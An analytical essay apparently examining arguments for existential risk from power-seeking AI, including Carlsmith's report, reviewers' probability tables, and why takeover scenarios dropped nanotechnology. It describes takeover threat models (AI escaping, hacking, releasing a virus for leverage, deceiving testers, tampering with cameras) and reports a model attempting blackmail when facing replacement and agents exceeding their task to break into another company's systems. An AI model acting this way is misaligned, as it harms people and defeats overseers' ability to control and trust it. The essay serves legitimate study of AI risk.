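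In the entry on technology development, Carlsmith calls advanced technology "a clear route to power" and gives the examples of better computer hardware, rapid and precise manufacturing, and advanced weapons. An AI that cannot get enough of such technology might try to develop or improve it. He warns that this could take a lot of time and resources, because some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments. The list does not name nanotechnology, although "rapid and precise manufacturing" is broad enough to include it. New technology is one of many things that could help an AI gain power, and Carlsmith also thought an AI might do so mainly by peaceful means, such as selling people things they value.

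He included the list partly to show how much could go wrong for the AI. An AI that is good at hacking in absolute terms may still fail against the defences of its time, and outperforming the best individual workers does not mean outperforming a large organisation with its own AI.

The report does not assume a particular kind of take-off either. Carlsmith distinguished five possibilities: fast progress, a break with past trends, one actor getting far ahead, an intelligence explosion in which AI speeds up AI progress, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. These need not occur together, since progress could be fast, for example, without leaving anyone far ahead. He thought serious danger could arise without any of the five.

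He reasoned that people can lose power to many actors even if no single one dominates. No single person or government rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in it. If nearly all the most capable AI systems sought power, and the same systems drove most scientific and economic growth, he thought the human position would be "tenuous" even if the systems competed with one another. Take-off speed still affects the probabilities, because a slower take-off gives people more time to learn from failures and correct them.

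### Why people would deploy systems they distrust

Companies do not usually sell products that attack their customers. Carlsmith accepted that if developers could not stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, there would probably be few such robots. He worried more about systems that are extremely useful and behave well in tests.

To explain why people might use such systems despite their doubts, Carlsmith imagined that scientists had engineered chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and, with the right rewards of food and entertainment, can get them to design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning military strategies. But the chimps do not care about helping people, and they would seize power if that got them more food.

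Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows that the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. Refusing their help would mean more deaths. Politicians can also use the chimps to win elections, and companies and armies that refuse to use them fall behind their rivals. As people rely on the chimps for more and more, the chimps meet new situations, and in some of these they would benefit from taking power. This can happen even if nobody is wrong about what the chimps are like.

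The analogy is persuasive about temptation, but it takes the chimps' motives for granted. Developers train AI systems and can try to make them care about the right things, so the analogy supports the premises about deployment but gives no evidence that alignment is difficult. Even so, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote in his review of the report, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that the reasons people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than anything else in the report.

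Deception would make the decision to deploy a system harder. A system that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to pass its tests, whatever it planned to do later. If developers penalise it for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they cannot catch. Many developers would also face this decision, and the more careful ones may cut corners to keep up with the rest. Carlsmith did not think this was inevitable. Drug companies also compete fiercely, but regulation and legal liability stop them from abandoning safety.

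### Does a long list of premises make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying their estimated probabilities, which can be done to almost anything. For example, in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of being nominated. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages probably has strengths that will also help in the next three, so the later chances should have been well above 50%.

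Soares feared that Carlsmith had made the same mistake. People who want to sound reasonably unsure tend towards 50% at each step. Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

Soares preferred a three-premise version from the report's appendix. Its premises are that the systems will be feasible, that aligning them will be much harder than making them attractive to deploy, and that the result will be catastrophic. He gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. When he quickly assigned probabilities to all six premises, he got 69%, and he suspected that the longer list had lowered even his own answer.

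Soares also applied the method to humanity's survival. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He did not endorse these figures, but used them to show that the method makes whichever outcome has to meet the list of conditions look unlikely.

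Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. For example, the chance that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny. He argued that the premises should match the real structure of the problem. If one cause, such as general incompetence, would make several premises true together, the argument should include that cause explicitly. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions.

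Carlsmith's own three-premise version used probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A related worry is that catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might escape before anyone chose to deploy it. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, his estimate of 5% would become 10%. Another participant, who had forecasting experience, defended the method, arguing that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of dramatic events until they think through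 each thing that would have to happen first.

Daniel Kokotajlo's figures for the same six premises multiply to 44%, so the format does not force a low answer on someone who finds every step likely. Soares's criticism is more convincing when aimed at particular numbers. Carlsmith himself came to suspect that he had underestimated how much evidence a trillion dollars of damage would provide that humanity would be permanently disempowered.

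### How the reviewers' numbers compare

Besides Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, the people Open Philanthropy asked to review the report included the AI researchers Neel Nanda and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, and Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. All figures in the table are percentages.

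| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
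| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The overall probabilities do not always equal the product of the six premise probabilities. Kokotajlo's overall probability is higher than his product of 44%, and the superforecasters' 1% is about five times the product of theirs.

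Thorstad's total is about one in five million, and Kokotajlo's is more than three million times as large. A gap of that size is better evidence of how differently people reason than of anything about AI, and an average of the two would mean very little. The superforecasters' answers are more useful because they show where the disagreement lies. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build these systems and find them hard to align, but they gave only a 5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to a permanent loss of power.

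Aschenbrenner was similarly optimistic. He thought people could correct misbehaving AI fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, cybersecurity and control over computing power, unless progress was very sudden or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time.

Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical results that others had used to support the idea, including a 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Garfinkel also found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report.

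In 2023, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow illustrated the difficulty with his own decision not to try to become a billionaire. The money would help him pursue his ends, but the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. For the same reasons, an AI might not seek power even if it could benefit from it. Carlsmith later conceded that his report had paid too little attention to such trade-offs. The objection is stronger without nanotechnology, because a takeover that needs years of work and thousands of helpers is less worth attempting for an AI than one that takes a week.

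Garfinkel also raised a problem about large collections of AI systems. Thousands of people and many separate programs built the International Space Station, and AI systems might divide such work similarly. An automated company could then seek power even if none of its parts did. Garfinkel was more hopeful about this case, because people could keep control of some of the connections between the parts. Carlsmith agreed, and remarked that predicting Google's behaviour by treating it as one very large human would often give wrong answers.

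### What the disempowerment premise has to carry

Removing nanotechnology barely affects the first three premises. Companies would still want AI that plans, and aligning it would be no easier. The change mainly weakens the premise about disempowerment, and Carlsmith told Soares something similar. Among the ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage, nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening to him, especially combined with almost unlimited hacking. Without them, he found takeover scenarios harder to imagine. Persuasion, economic success and the seizure of ordinary weapons became less convincing as routes, especially if the AI could not hack into any system it chose.

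Soares answered that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics were easily enough. Of the items other than nanotechnology, manipulation of minds and unknown physics are at least as speculative as nanotechnology, and hacking and biotechnology cannot by themselves replace the people who keep an AI's computers running.

Soares also relied on nanotechnology to argue that warning shots would be rare. He argued that an AI which understood 90% of what it needed to build nanomachines would not get 90% of their effect, so it might go from fairly harmless to unstoppable with little in between. Carlsmith objected that most technologies improve by degrees. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and many years passed before one could cross the Atlantic. His objection is stronger for an AI that depends on money, factories and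 human allies, because such an AI can do visible damage with only half of what it needs, which would give people more chances to stop it.

Soares argued that governments might fail to act on the warning from an early AI disaster. He pointed to COVID-19, which cost the world trillions of dollars without leading to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that some countries turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments might ban AI research and threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares accepted that this could happen but thought such a partial disaster unlikely.

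Carlsmith never gave a separate figure for a world without nanotechnology, but his total falls in proportion to any reduction these considerations make to his 40% for the disempowerment premise. With his other figures unchanged, halving that premise to 20% gives a total of 2.6%, and using the superforecasters' 5% gives about 0.6%. Even 0.6% is a large risk for a catastrophe of this kind, but it is well below the "more than 10%" in his 2022 note.

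The meaning of disempowerment also matters. Garfinkel found it hard to give a probability because he was unsure what a world of disempowered humans would look like or how its AI systems would exercise power. Carlsmith said he mostly imagined people being killed, imprisoned or ruled by an AI government, or losing the resources to pursue their aims. Of the possible forms of disempowerment, nanotechnology most strengthened the case for extinction soon after a takeover. Without nanotechnology, an AI would probably have to rule for years over people who still ran its power stations, so the hardest part of the premise to justify is that disempowerment would be permanent.

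### The premises in 2026

Carlsmith's timelines and incentives premises are much harder to doubt than they were in 2021. AI has already beaten elite debaters at persuasion, one of the tasks he named, and companies spend billions of dollars building agents that plan. Epoch AI's tests suggest that models still cannot take over a researcher's whole job, but the deadline of 2070 is 44 years away. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises the overall probability from 5% to just under 10%. That may still be too low, because Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty allowed for the possibility of decades of further research, and early arrival would leave much less time for it.

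The evidence on alignment is mixed. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional office scenarios. In one, the model received information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the result shows what the model could do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence because nobody designed it. OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and broke into another company's systems, although they were trying to raise a test score, not gain lasting power.

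Both cases fit, or nearly fit, what Carlsmith meant by warning shots. Developers have sometimes responded well to such evidence, as when Anthropic dropped the training that had made Claude lie and make threats in a simulated market.

OpenAI faced a clearer deployment decision in September 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

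The GPT-6.1 Astra case counts for the alignment premise, since one of the world's best-funded developers had built a capable model that it could not trust. It also counts against the idea that companies will release whatever they build, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model and did not, unlike the fictional committee in *AI 2027*. But OpenAI could see the model misbehave, and Carlsmith expected obvious failures to keep a system off the market. He was concerned about models that pass their tests. A good test result alone cannot show whether developers have fixed a problem or taught the model to hide it. One company's caution also does not show what its competitors would do with a similar model.

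These events have little bearing on disempowerment. The July agents did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market because it still controlled the computers running the model.

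## Changed beliefs or changed presentation

Carlsmith told Soares that he found a takeover harder to imagine without nanotechnology, but he didn't mention nanotechnology in any of his six premises. Christiano had already left it out of his 2019 post, and Karnofsky mentioned it only in a footnote in 2022.

An author's motives do not determine whether an argument is sound, but they affect how much weight a reader should give the author's confidence. Suppose someone expects a takeover because they think AI will invent nanotechnology, but tells audiences a story about hackers and factories because it seems more sensible. Their confidence comes from a belief about nanotechnology that the audience never heard, so it is no reason to find the story more convincing.

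There are four obvious explanations for the change.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Authors changed their minds | People who used to rely on nanotechnology now call it impossible, distant or too late to matter |
| Authors kept their beliefs but chose a more acceptable example | They still expect nanotechnology and tell sympathetic readers so, but leave it out for everyone else |
| Authors wanted an argument with fewer premises | They set the new argument beside the old one and explain that the conclusion holds without nanotechnology |
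| New authors became prominent | The people making the new arguments never relied on nanotechnology, and those who did carry on as before |

An argument with fewer premises is usually also easier to accept, so an author's other omissions can help show why they left out nanotechnology. An author who wants fewer premises will drop any assumption the conclusion doesn't need, even a respectable one, while an author who mainly wants to sound sensible will drop whatever sounds strange, even if it follows from the argument.

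Some authors explained their choices, usually in a sentence or two. Beyond that, readers can only infer their motives from dates, omissions and what they wrote elsewhere.

### Doubts about the technology

Nanotechnology had disappointed its supporters well before 2019. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. In June 2015 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, published a review of nanotechnology's risks on the GiveWell website. It found a few small non-profits working on the subject and little explicit attention from universities, although scientists were actively studying DNA nanotechnology and scanning-probe microscopes, which might help make it possible. Karnofsky therefore had good reason to know, seven years before he wrote about AI takeover, that a case built on nanotechnology would rest on a neglected field, though whether this influenced him is a guess.

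The most detailed criticism came in 2023 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It began with the "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin*, a phrase titotal could not find before Yudkowsky used it in 2021. The nearest real research was a project begun in the early 2000s, whose main figures were the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They planned to build diamond-like structures by mechanically moving atoms into place, and hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030.

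One of their first problems was how to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and pull the tool away without pulling the atoms off. In one set of simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Later simulations gave much better results for germanium, which titotal found hard to believe. The project's one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, had only a few poor images of the diamond surface after ten months and switched to silicon. At the current pace of research, titotal guessed, this kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it ever came.

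This is a good reason to doubt that people will build nanotechnology soon, but a weaker one to doubt that a superintelligence could. One commenter made that point by asking what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with an obedient country working for them. The commenter guessed about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only 5% that it would use diamond-like materials. In reply, titotal argued that the AIs would have to wait for experiments run at human speed or build automated laboratories first, and that somebody involved would probably raise the alarm.

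The critique appeared too late to have influenced Christiano in 2019, Carlsmith in 2021 or Karnofsky in 2022. The diamond experiments had failed more than a decade earlier, so all three could have known about them. But neither Christiano nor Karnofsky mentioned the state of nanotechnology research when explaining their approach.

### A change of mind about take-off

Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a different change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). Early arguments, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, assumed that AI would make a sudden jump in ability. Adamczewski argued that they needed this assumption because, without a jump, it is hard to see how one system could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, or why people would not catch weaker systems trying to deceive them and correct the problem by trial and error.

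Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued that misalignment was a risk without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Others wrote about AI misuse, great-power war, or competition that gradually erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the older ones.

Arguments that rely on nanotechnology suit a world in which AI ability jumps suddenly. An AI whose rivals are only months behind needs a weapon that wins within months. If many AIs of similar ability spread through the economy over several years, none has such a lead, but together they have time to gain ordinary kinds of power. One of Adamczewski's readers observed that the older argument depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while the newer one depends on the gap between AIs and people. An author who came to expect a gradual take-off could therefore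 stop writing about nanotechnology without changing their opinion of nanotechnology itself.

Christiano came close to confirming this in 2022, in a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He expected that before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people in less exotic ways or have transformed human research. He could expect this and still think nanotechnology was possible. There is no sign that he had ever expected a different order of events, so the reply is better evidence of what he believed than of a change in his beliefs.

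Adamczewski warned that it was not always clear which arguments actually motivated people, and asked them to say which ones did. A commenter added that many who worried about a sudden jump had thought it less than 50% likely, perhaps much less, but still worth preparing for. Such a person could write about a sudden jump one year and slow take-off the next without changing their mind about either.

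A survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published in 2021 suggests that there had been no general change of belief. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the likelihood of several scenarios, including a takeover by a single superintelligence, as in Bostrom's book, and the scenarios in both parts of Christiano's post. They disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Because the survey recorded opinions at one moment and covered routes to catastrophe rather than nanotechnology, it cannot show how many people had changed their minds, or why.

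### Choosing an example that people will accept

The worry that nanotechnology put people off was public by June 2013, almost six years before Christiano's post. A doctoral student in materials science, using the name leplen, raised it in *For FAI* on the forum LessWrong. (FAI is short for "friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI.) Leplen compared building with atoms to making a Lego model by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. To leplen, casual talk of AIs that solve protein folding and then build tiny robots sounded like the work of cranks, and the prospect of showing such writing to colleagues was worrying.

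Leplen also thought nanotechnology was unnecessary to the argument, because an AI somewhat cleverer and more determined than a typical human leader could take over by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. Leplen added that AI together with nanotechnology is less probable than AI alone. This one short post therefore combines doubt about the physics, worry about credibility and a wish for fewer premises. Since one person can have all these motives at once, assigning a single motive to authors who said less about themselves is risky.

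Yudkowsky replied that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) already contained the physics. Leplen answered that the question might be settled for Yudkowsky but wasn't for his audience. Annoyed, Yudkowsky complained about critics who say a claim has no support, learn that it has plenty, and then object that it is bad publicity anyway. He was willing to hear the objection about publicity from someone who first withdrew the objection about lack of support.

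Other participants in the *For FAI* discussion defended nanotechnology as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, or as a vivid way to teach people who assume a computer can never act without human help. One, who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology from about 1997 to 2003, thought Drexler had the physics right but that an AI would need longer to build nanotechnology than Yudkowsky expected. Another warned that if nanotechnology is a real danger, people who joined the cause because of a story without it might later oppose the precautions it calls for.

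Leplen's worry turned out to be realistic. Émile Torres, a well-known critic of those who worry most about AI risk, later cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss that risk. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. Yudkowsky, the author most closely associated with nanotechnology, had changed his presentation without changing his belief. As titotal pointed out, covalent bonds already hold together the molecules of every living thing, so the new phrase did not distinguish Yudkowsky's machines from ordinary bacteria.

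In the same year Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, reported that when people were very sceptical about nanotechnology but insisted on a concrete story, he sometimes described an AI that spreads a disease and controls the drug that holds it off. He said they seemed to find this more convincing and less like science fiction. But he had tried it on fewer than ten people, all of whom already doubted nanotechnology, and he judged their reactions himself, so his report is poor evidence about which examples work best. It is still good evidence that some people chose examples for their effect on listeners.

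Yudkowsky had objected that a pandemic would leave the AI without factories of its own. He also feared that it would make people think of films in which the heroes defeat the disease and hunt down the AI's hidden lair, whereas he thought everyone would simply fall over dead. Bushnaq replied that, in his conversations, people seemed readier to understand that a story can resemble a film without ending like one than to accept any scenario with a hint of Drexler's nanotechnology. Concern about the audience was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for keeping the nanotechnology example, so it does not always favour ordinary examples.

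In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky wrote that many people find the idea of AI going to war with humans comical, and that he would try to make it "feel more serious and real". That aim concerns presentation, but he also wrote that the danger did not rely on superintelligence, which is a claim about how many premises the conclusion needs. He neither hid nor rejected the older argument. He summarised Bostrom's case, told readers who found it convincing that they could skip the next part, and referred them in a footnote to an explanation of nanotechnology on the website Wait But Why.

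He also left out superintelligence, although he took it seriously, which supports the same conclusion. He kept the premise that AIs work together to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", even though he expected the discussion to feel "wacky". If he had cared only about sounding sensible, he would have made that premise less conspicuous.

### The missing robot armies

In a discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman accused Christiano of leaving out robot armies, which are more familiar than nanotechnology. He wrote that the phrasing of this post and others like it misled readers into thinking that no robot army ever seizes control of the world. Shulman thought Christiano's scenarios implied that one would, because by the time AI systems came into conflict with people, every effective army would consist of machines, and even a united humanity could not defeat them.

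As evidence, Shulman cited Dylan Matthews's Vox article about the post. Matthews wrote that the first scenario involved human irrelevance and not exactly extinction. He described the second as a breakdown of society, after which persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people still follow. He also took "influence" to mean influence over people, like a company founder's influence over investors. Shulman understood the term more broadly. In his view, systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, as living things do, and this brings them into conflict with humans whenever they can gain from conflict.

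Christiano agreed that Matthews had made a mistake and that the word "influence" had probably encouraged it. He considered control of the military a central example of influence, but accepted that the word did not bring it to mind. He had chosen "influence" over "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about definitions. He said that Part II really was more like the *Terminator* films.

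Even so, Christiano was reluctant to emphasise robot armies. He expected people to lose control before machines could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a straightforward war. If he stressed the war, readers might think that unity and stability would solve the problem, when they would only delay it. Shulman accepted that AIs might act earlier or use other tools, but he thought AI would end up controlling the means of coercion in each case, and that it would help readers to know this. He suggested that Christiano had focused so much on how the world gets onto a bad path that he had failed to make clear where it leads.

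Christiano conceded a miscommunication about the end state and agreed that the post's phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He stood by the image of military leaders giving an order and finding it ignored. He also agreed that robot armies were important to Part II.

He saw Part I differently. The only problem there is that people cannot specify the right goals, and he did not expect that to lead to robot armies in the short term. Developers could train AI to act so that people rate videos of the results as acceptable, which would be enough to stop it from openly killing anyone. Things could still go badly wrong, but in ways too complicated for people to see in a video.

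He then admitted that Part I was misleading in another way, because the slow decline it described might be brief. He expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change. If machines had enclosed the sun in solar collectors by 2050, he wrote, it was not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought the most misleading sentence was the last one in Part I, which describes human values as a minor force by the time "we spread through the stars".

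Christiano gave three reasons for writing Part I as he had:

1. The early period is the last time when people could still prevent disaster. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is far too late. He thought a sensible person would react to that scenario with disbelief and put the blame on the point where people had lost control.
2. Picturing killer robots makes people underestimate how hard alignment is. They imagine that the task is to give AI a goal that stops it from killing everyone, and are then satisfied with solutions that he considered totally inadequate.
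3. He wanted to describe the part of the picture that would be reasonably accurate whether or not he was right about the singularity.

Shulman was not satisfied about the videos, since Christiano had written elsewhere that an AI judged by camera footage might tamper with the cameras. He asked whether Christiano was now confident that no company would build a system with that weakness, or whether the tampering just came a little before the robot armies. Christiano replied that he was describing the near misses he thought most likely, in which such crude failures come late. He argued that most plans to corrupt the cameras would pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after the tampering, perhaps within a year or so.

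The exchange is the best first-hand evidence of how Christiano decided what to include, although nobody in it mentioned nanotechnology. He expected robot armies but left them out of his post, so its calm tone is a poor guide to his beliefs. Leaving them out did not reduce the number of assumptions he needed, because the robot armies are a result of his argument. To that extent he had changed the presentation. His reasons were mostly about what readers should learn, though the first comes close to a worry about credibility, since he expected sensible people to find killer robots hard to believe.

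His third reason is that he wants the argument to need fewer premises, as he had said earlier in the discussion. Dai had argued that the old picture of a sudden takeover was still quite plausible. Christiano answered that it was particularly important to understand how things could fail in a "business as usual" world, so that people could separate their doubts that there is any risk from their doubts about things that would make it worse, such as war or a fast take-off.

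### Authors who kept nanotechnology

Nanotechnology still had supporters in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online resources, they argue at length that tiny machines could far outperform living cells. They think engineers could do much better than algae because evolution can improve a design only by small steps that each bring some advantage. They cite calculations by Freitas that machines using sunlight and air could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days. An AI with a lead of a few months could use such machines to destroy all its competitors.

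They still think a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as this, but they say their guess "isn't critical" to the book's argument. They also say they deliberately wrote a takeover in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. Twelve years after the argument with leplen, Yudkowsky had done much of what leplen wanted while keeping the belief leplen had questioned.

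Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarised the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). An AI called Sable gets copies of itself out of the company that made it, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and recruits human helpers. It cannot survive without people to maintain the data centres, so it releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but later causes cancer. People give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and use AI throughout the economy to replace lost workers. Eventually Sable no longer needs humans, because it has either enough robots and automated factories or nanotechnology, whichever comes first.

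The takeover therefore does not depend on nanotechnology in the sense used here, since robots could do the job if nanotechnology never arrived. However, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, also among the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares confirm that the book's ninth chapter includes molecular nanotechnology, in the form of artificial ribosomes and tiny molecular machines. They call the chapter their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible.

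In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they chose their story because it was "plausible and easy to write". They expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers would not believe, just as someone in 1925 would have struggled to believe a description of social media. They therefore call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Elsewhere on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they say they wanted the expansion of Sable, the story's AI, to be "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other plausible scenarios, and that they do not regard it as a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that stories can convince people in ways that dry reasoning cannot.

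These statements support the second explanation more directly than anything Christiano or Karnofsky wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect something like nanotechnology, told their readers so, and chose a more ordinary story partly because readers would find it easier to follow and believe. They also say that the conclusion does not need nanotechnology, which is the third explanation. Both explanations can be true, and their account does not show which reason mattered more to them.

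The video channel AI in Context adapted the Sable story into a 40-minute film that also had to cover the book's main arguments. In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the makers say they made most of their changes either to simplify the plot or to bring Sable closer to current AI systems. In the book, for example, Sable can reason in raw lists of numbers instead of ordinary language, which today's most powerful models do not do.

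Alexander thought even the book's version was too dramatic. In his Astral Codex Ten review, he wrote that he had joined the *AI 2027* team because it had learned to tell stories about superintelligence that did not sound like bad science fiction. But he attributed much of the difference to beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one AI that goes from harmless to terrifying too quickly for anyone to notice, while *AI 2027* describes systems that become misaligned during testing and gradually gain control of the economy because using them is profitable. He also observed that moderates and radicals both sincerely believe their own message, and that each group also thinks its message is better publicity. In such cases, readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether an author chose it out of belief or for publicity.

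Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also kept nanotechnology, but listed it among destructive technologies rather than as a means of takeover. Its inclusion is evidence against the idea that everyone had become too embarrassed to mention nanotechnology. Treating it separately from takeover is what one would expect from people who think nanotechnology may well arrive but that a takeover could happen before it does.

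### New authors and new facts

A reader of Adamczewski's essay proposed that the boundaries of the community concerned with AI risk had moved. Some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger from AI was its use by bad people, and by 2019 the community counted more of them as members. The same could be true of people who had always thought AI might take over by ordinary means.

Karnofsky fits this explanation well. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and only later came to regard AI as a leading risk. He never had a case based on nanotechnology to abandon, and Carlsmith does not seem to have had one either. Carlsmith wrote his premises so that they did not depend on any particular route to power. Judging by this structure, he seems to have wanted an argument that more people could accept step by step.

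By his own account, Shulman stressed more ordinary methods of takeover because public discussion had neglected them. He was not new to the subject, having worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Nor had he changed his mind about more exotic methods, as he still took self-copying biological machines seriously in 2023.

In his review, Alexander points to one more cause, a change in what companies do with AI. Around 2005, he recalled, people objected that nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI use the internet or get near a factory. Writers answered with elaborate schemes by which a confined AI might escape, and mail-order nanotechnology solved the same kind of problem. By 2025 companies were routinely connecting AI to the internet, and Alexander expected investors to compete to build automated factories for it. He thought the old objection was now laughable and that Yudkowsky and Soares were still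 working too hard to answer it.

This would be a change in beliefs about people's caution rather than about what nanotechnology can do. It explains *AI 2027* better than it explains Christiano's post, which appeared more than three years before ChatGPT. In 2019 Christiano could only assume that people would hand over much of the economy to AI.
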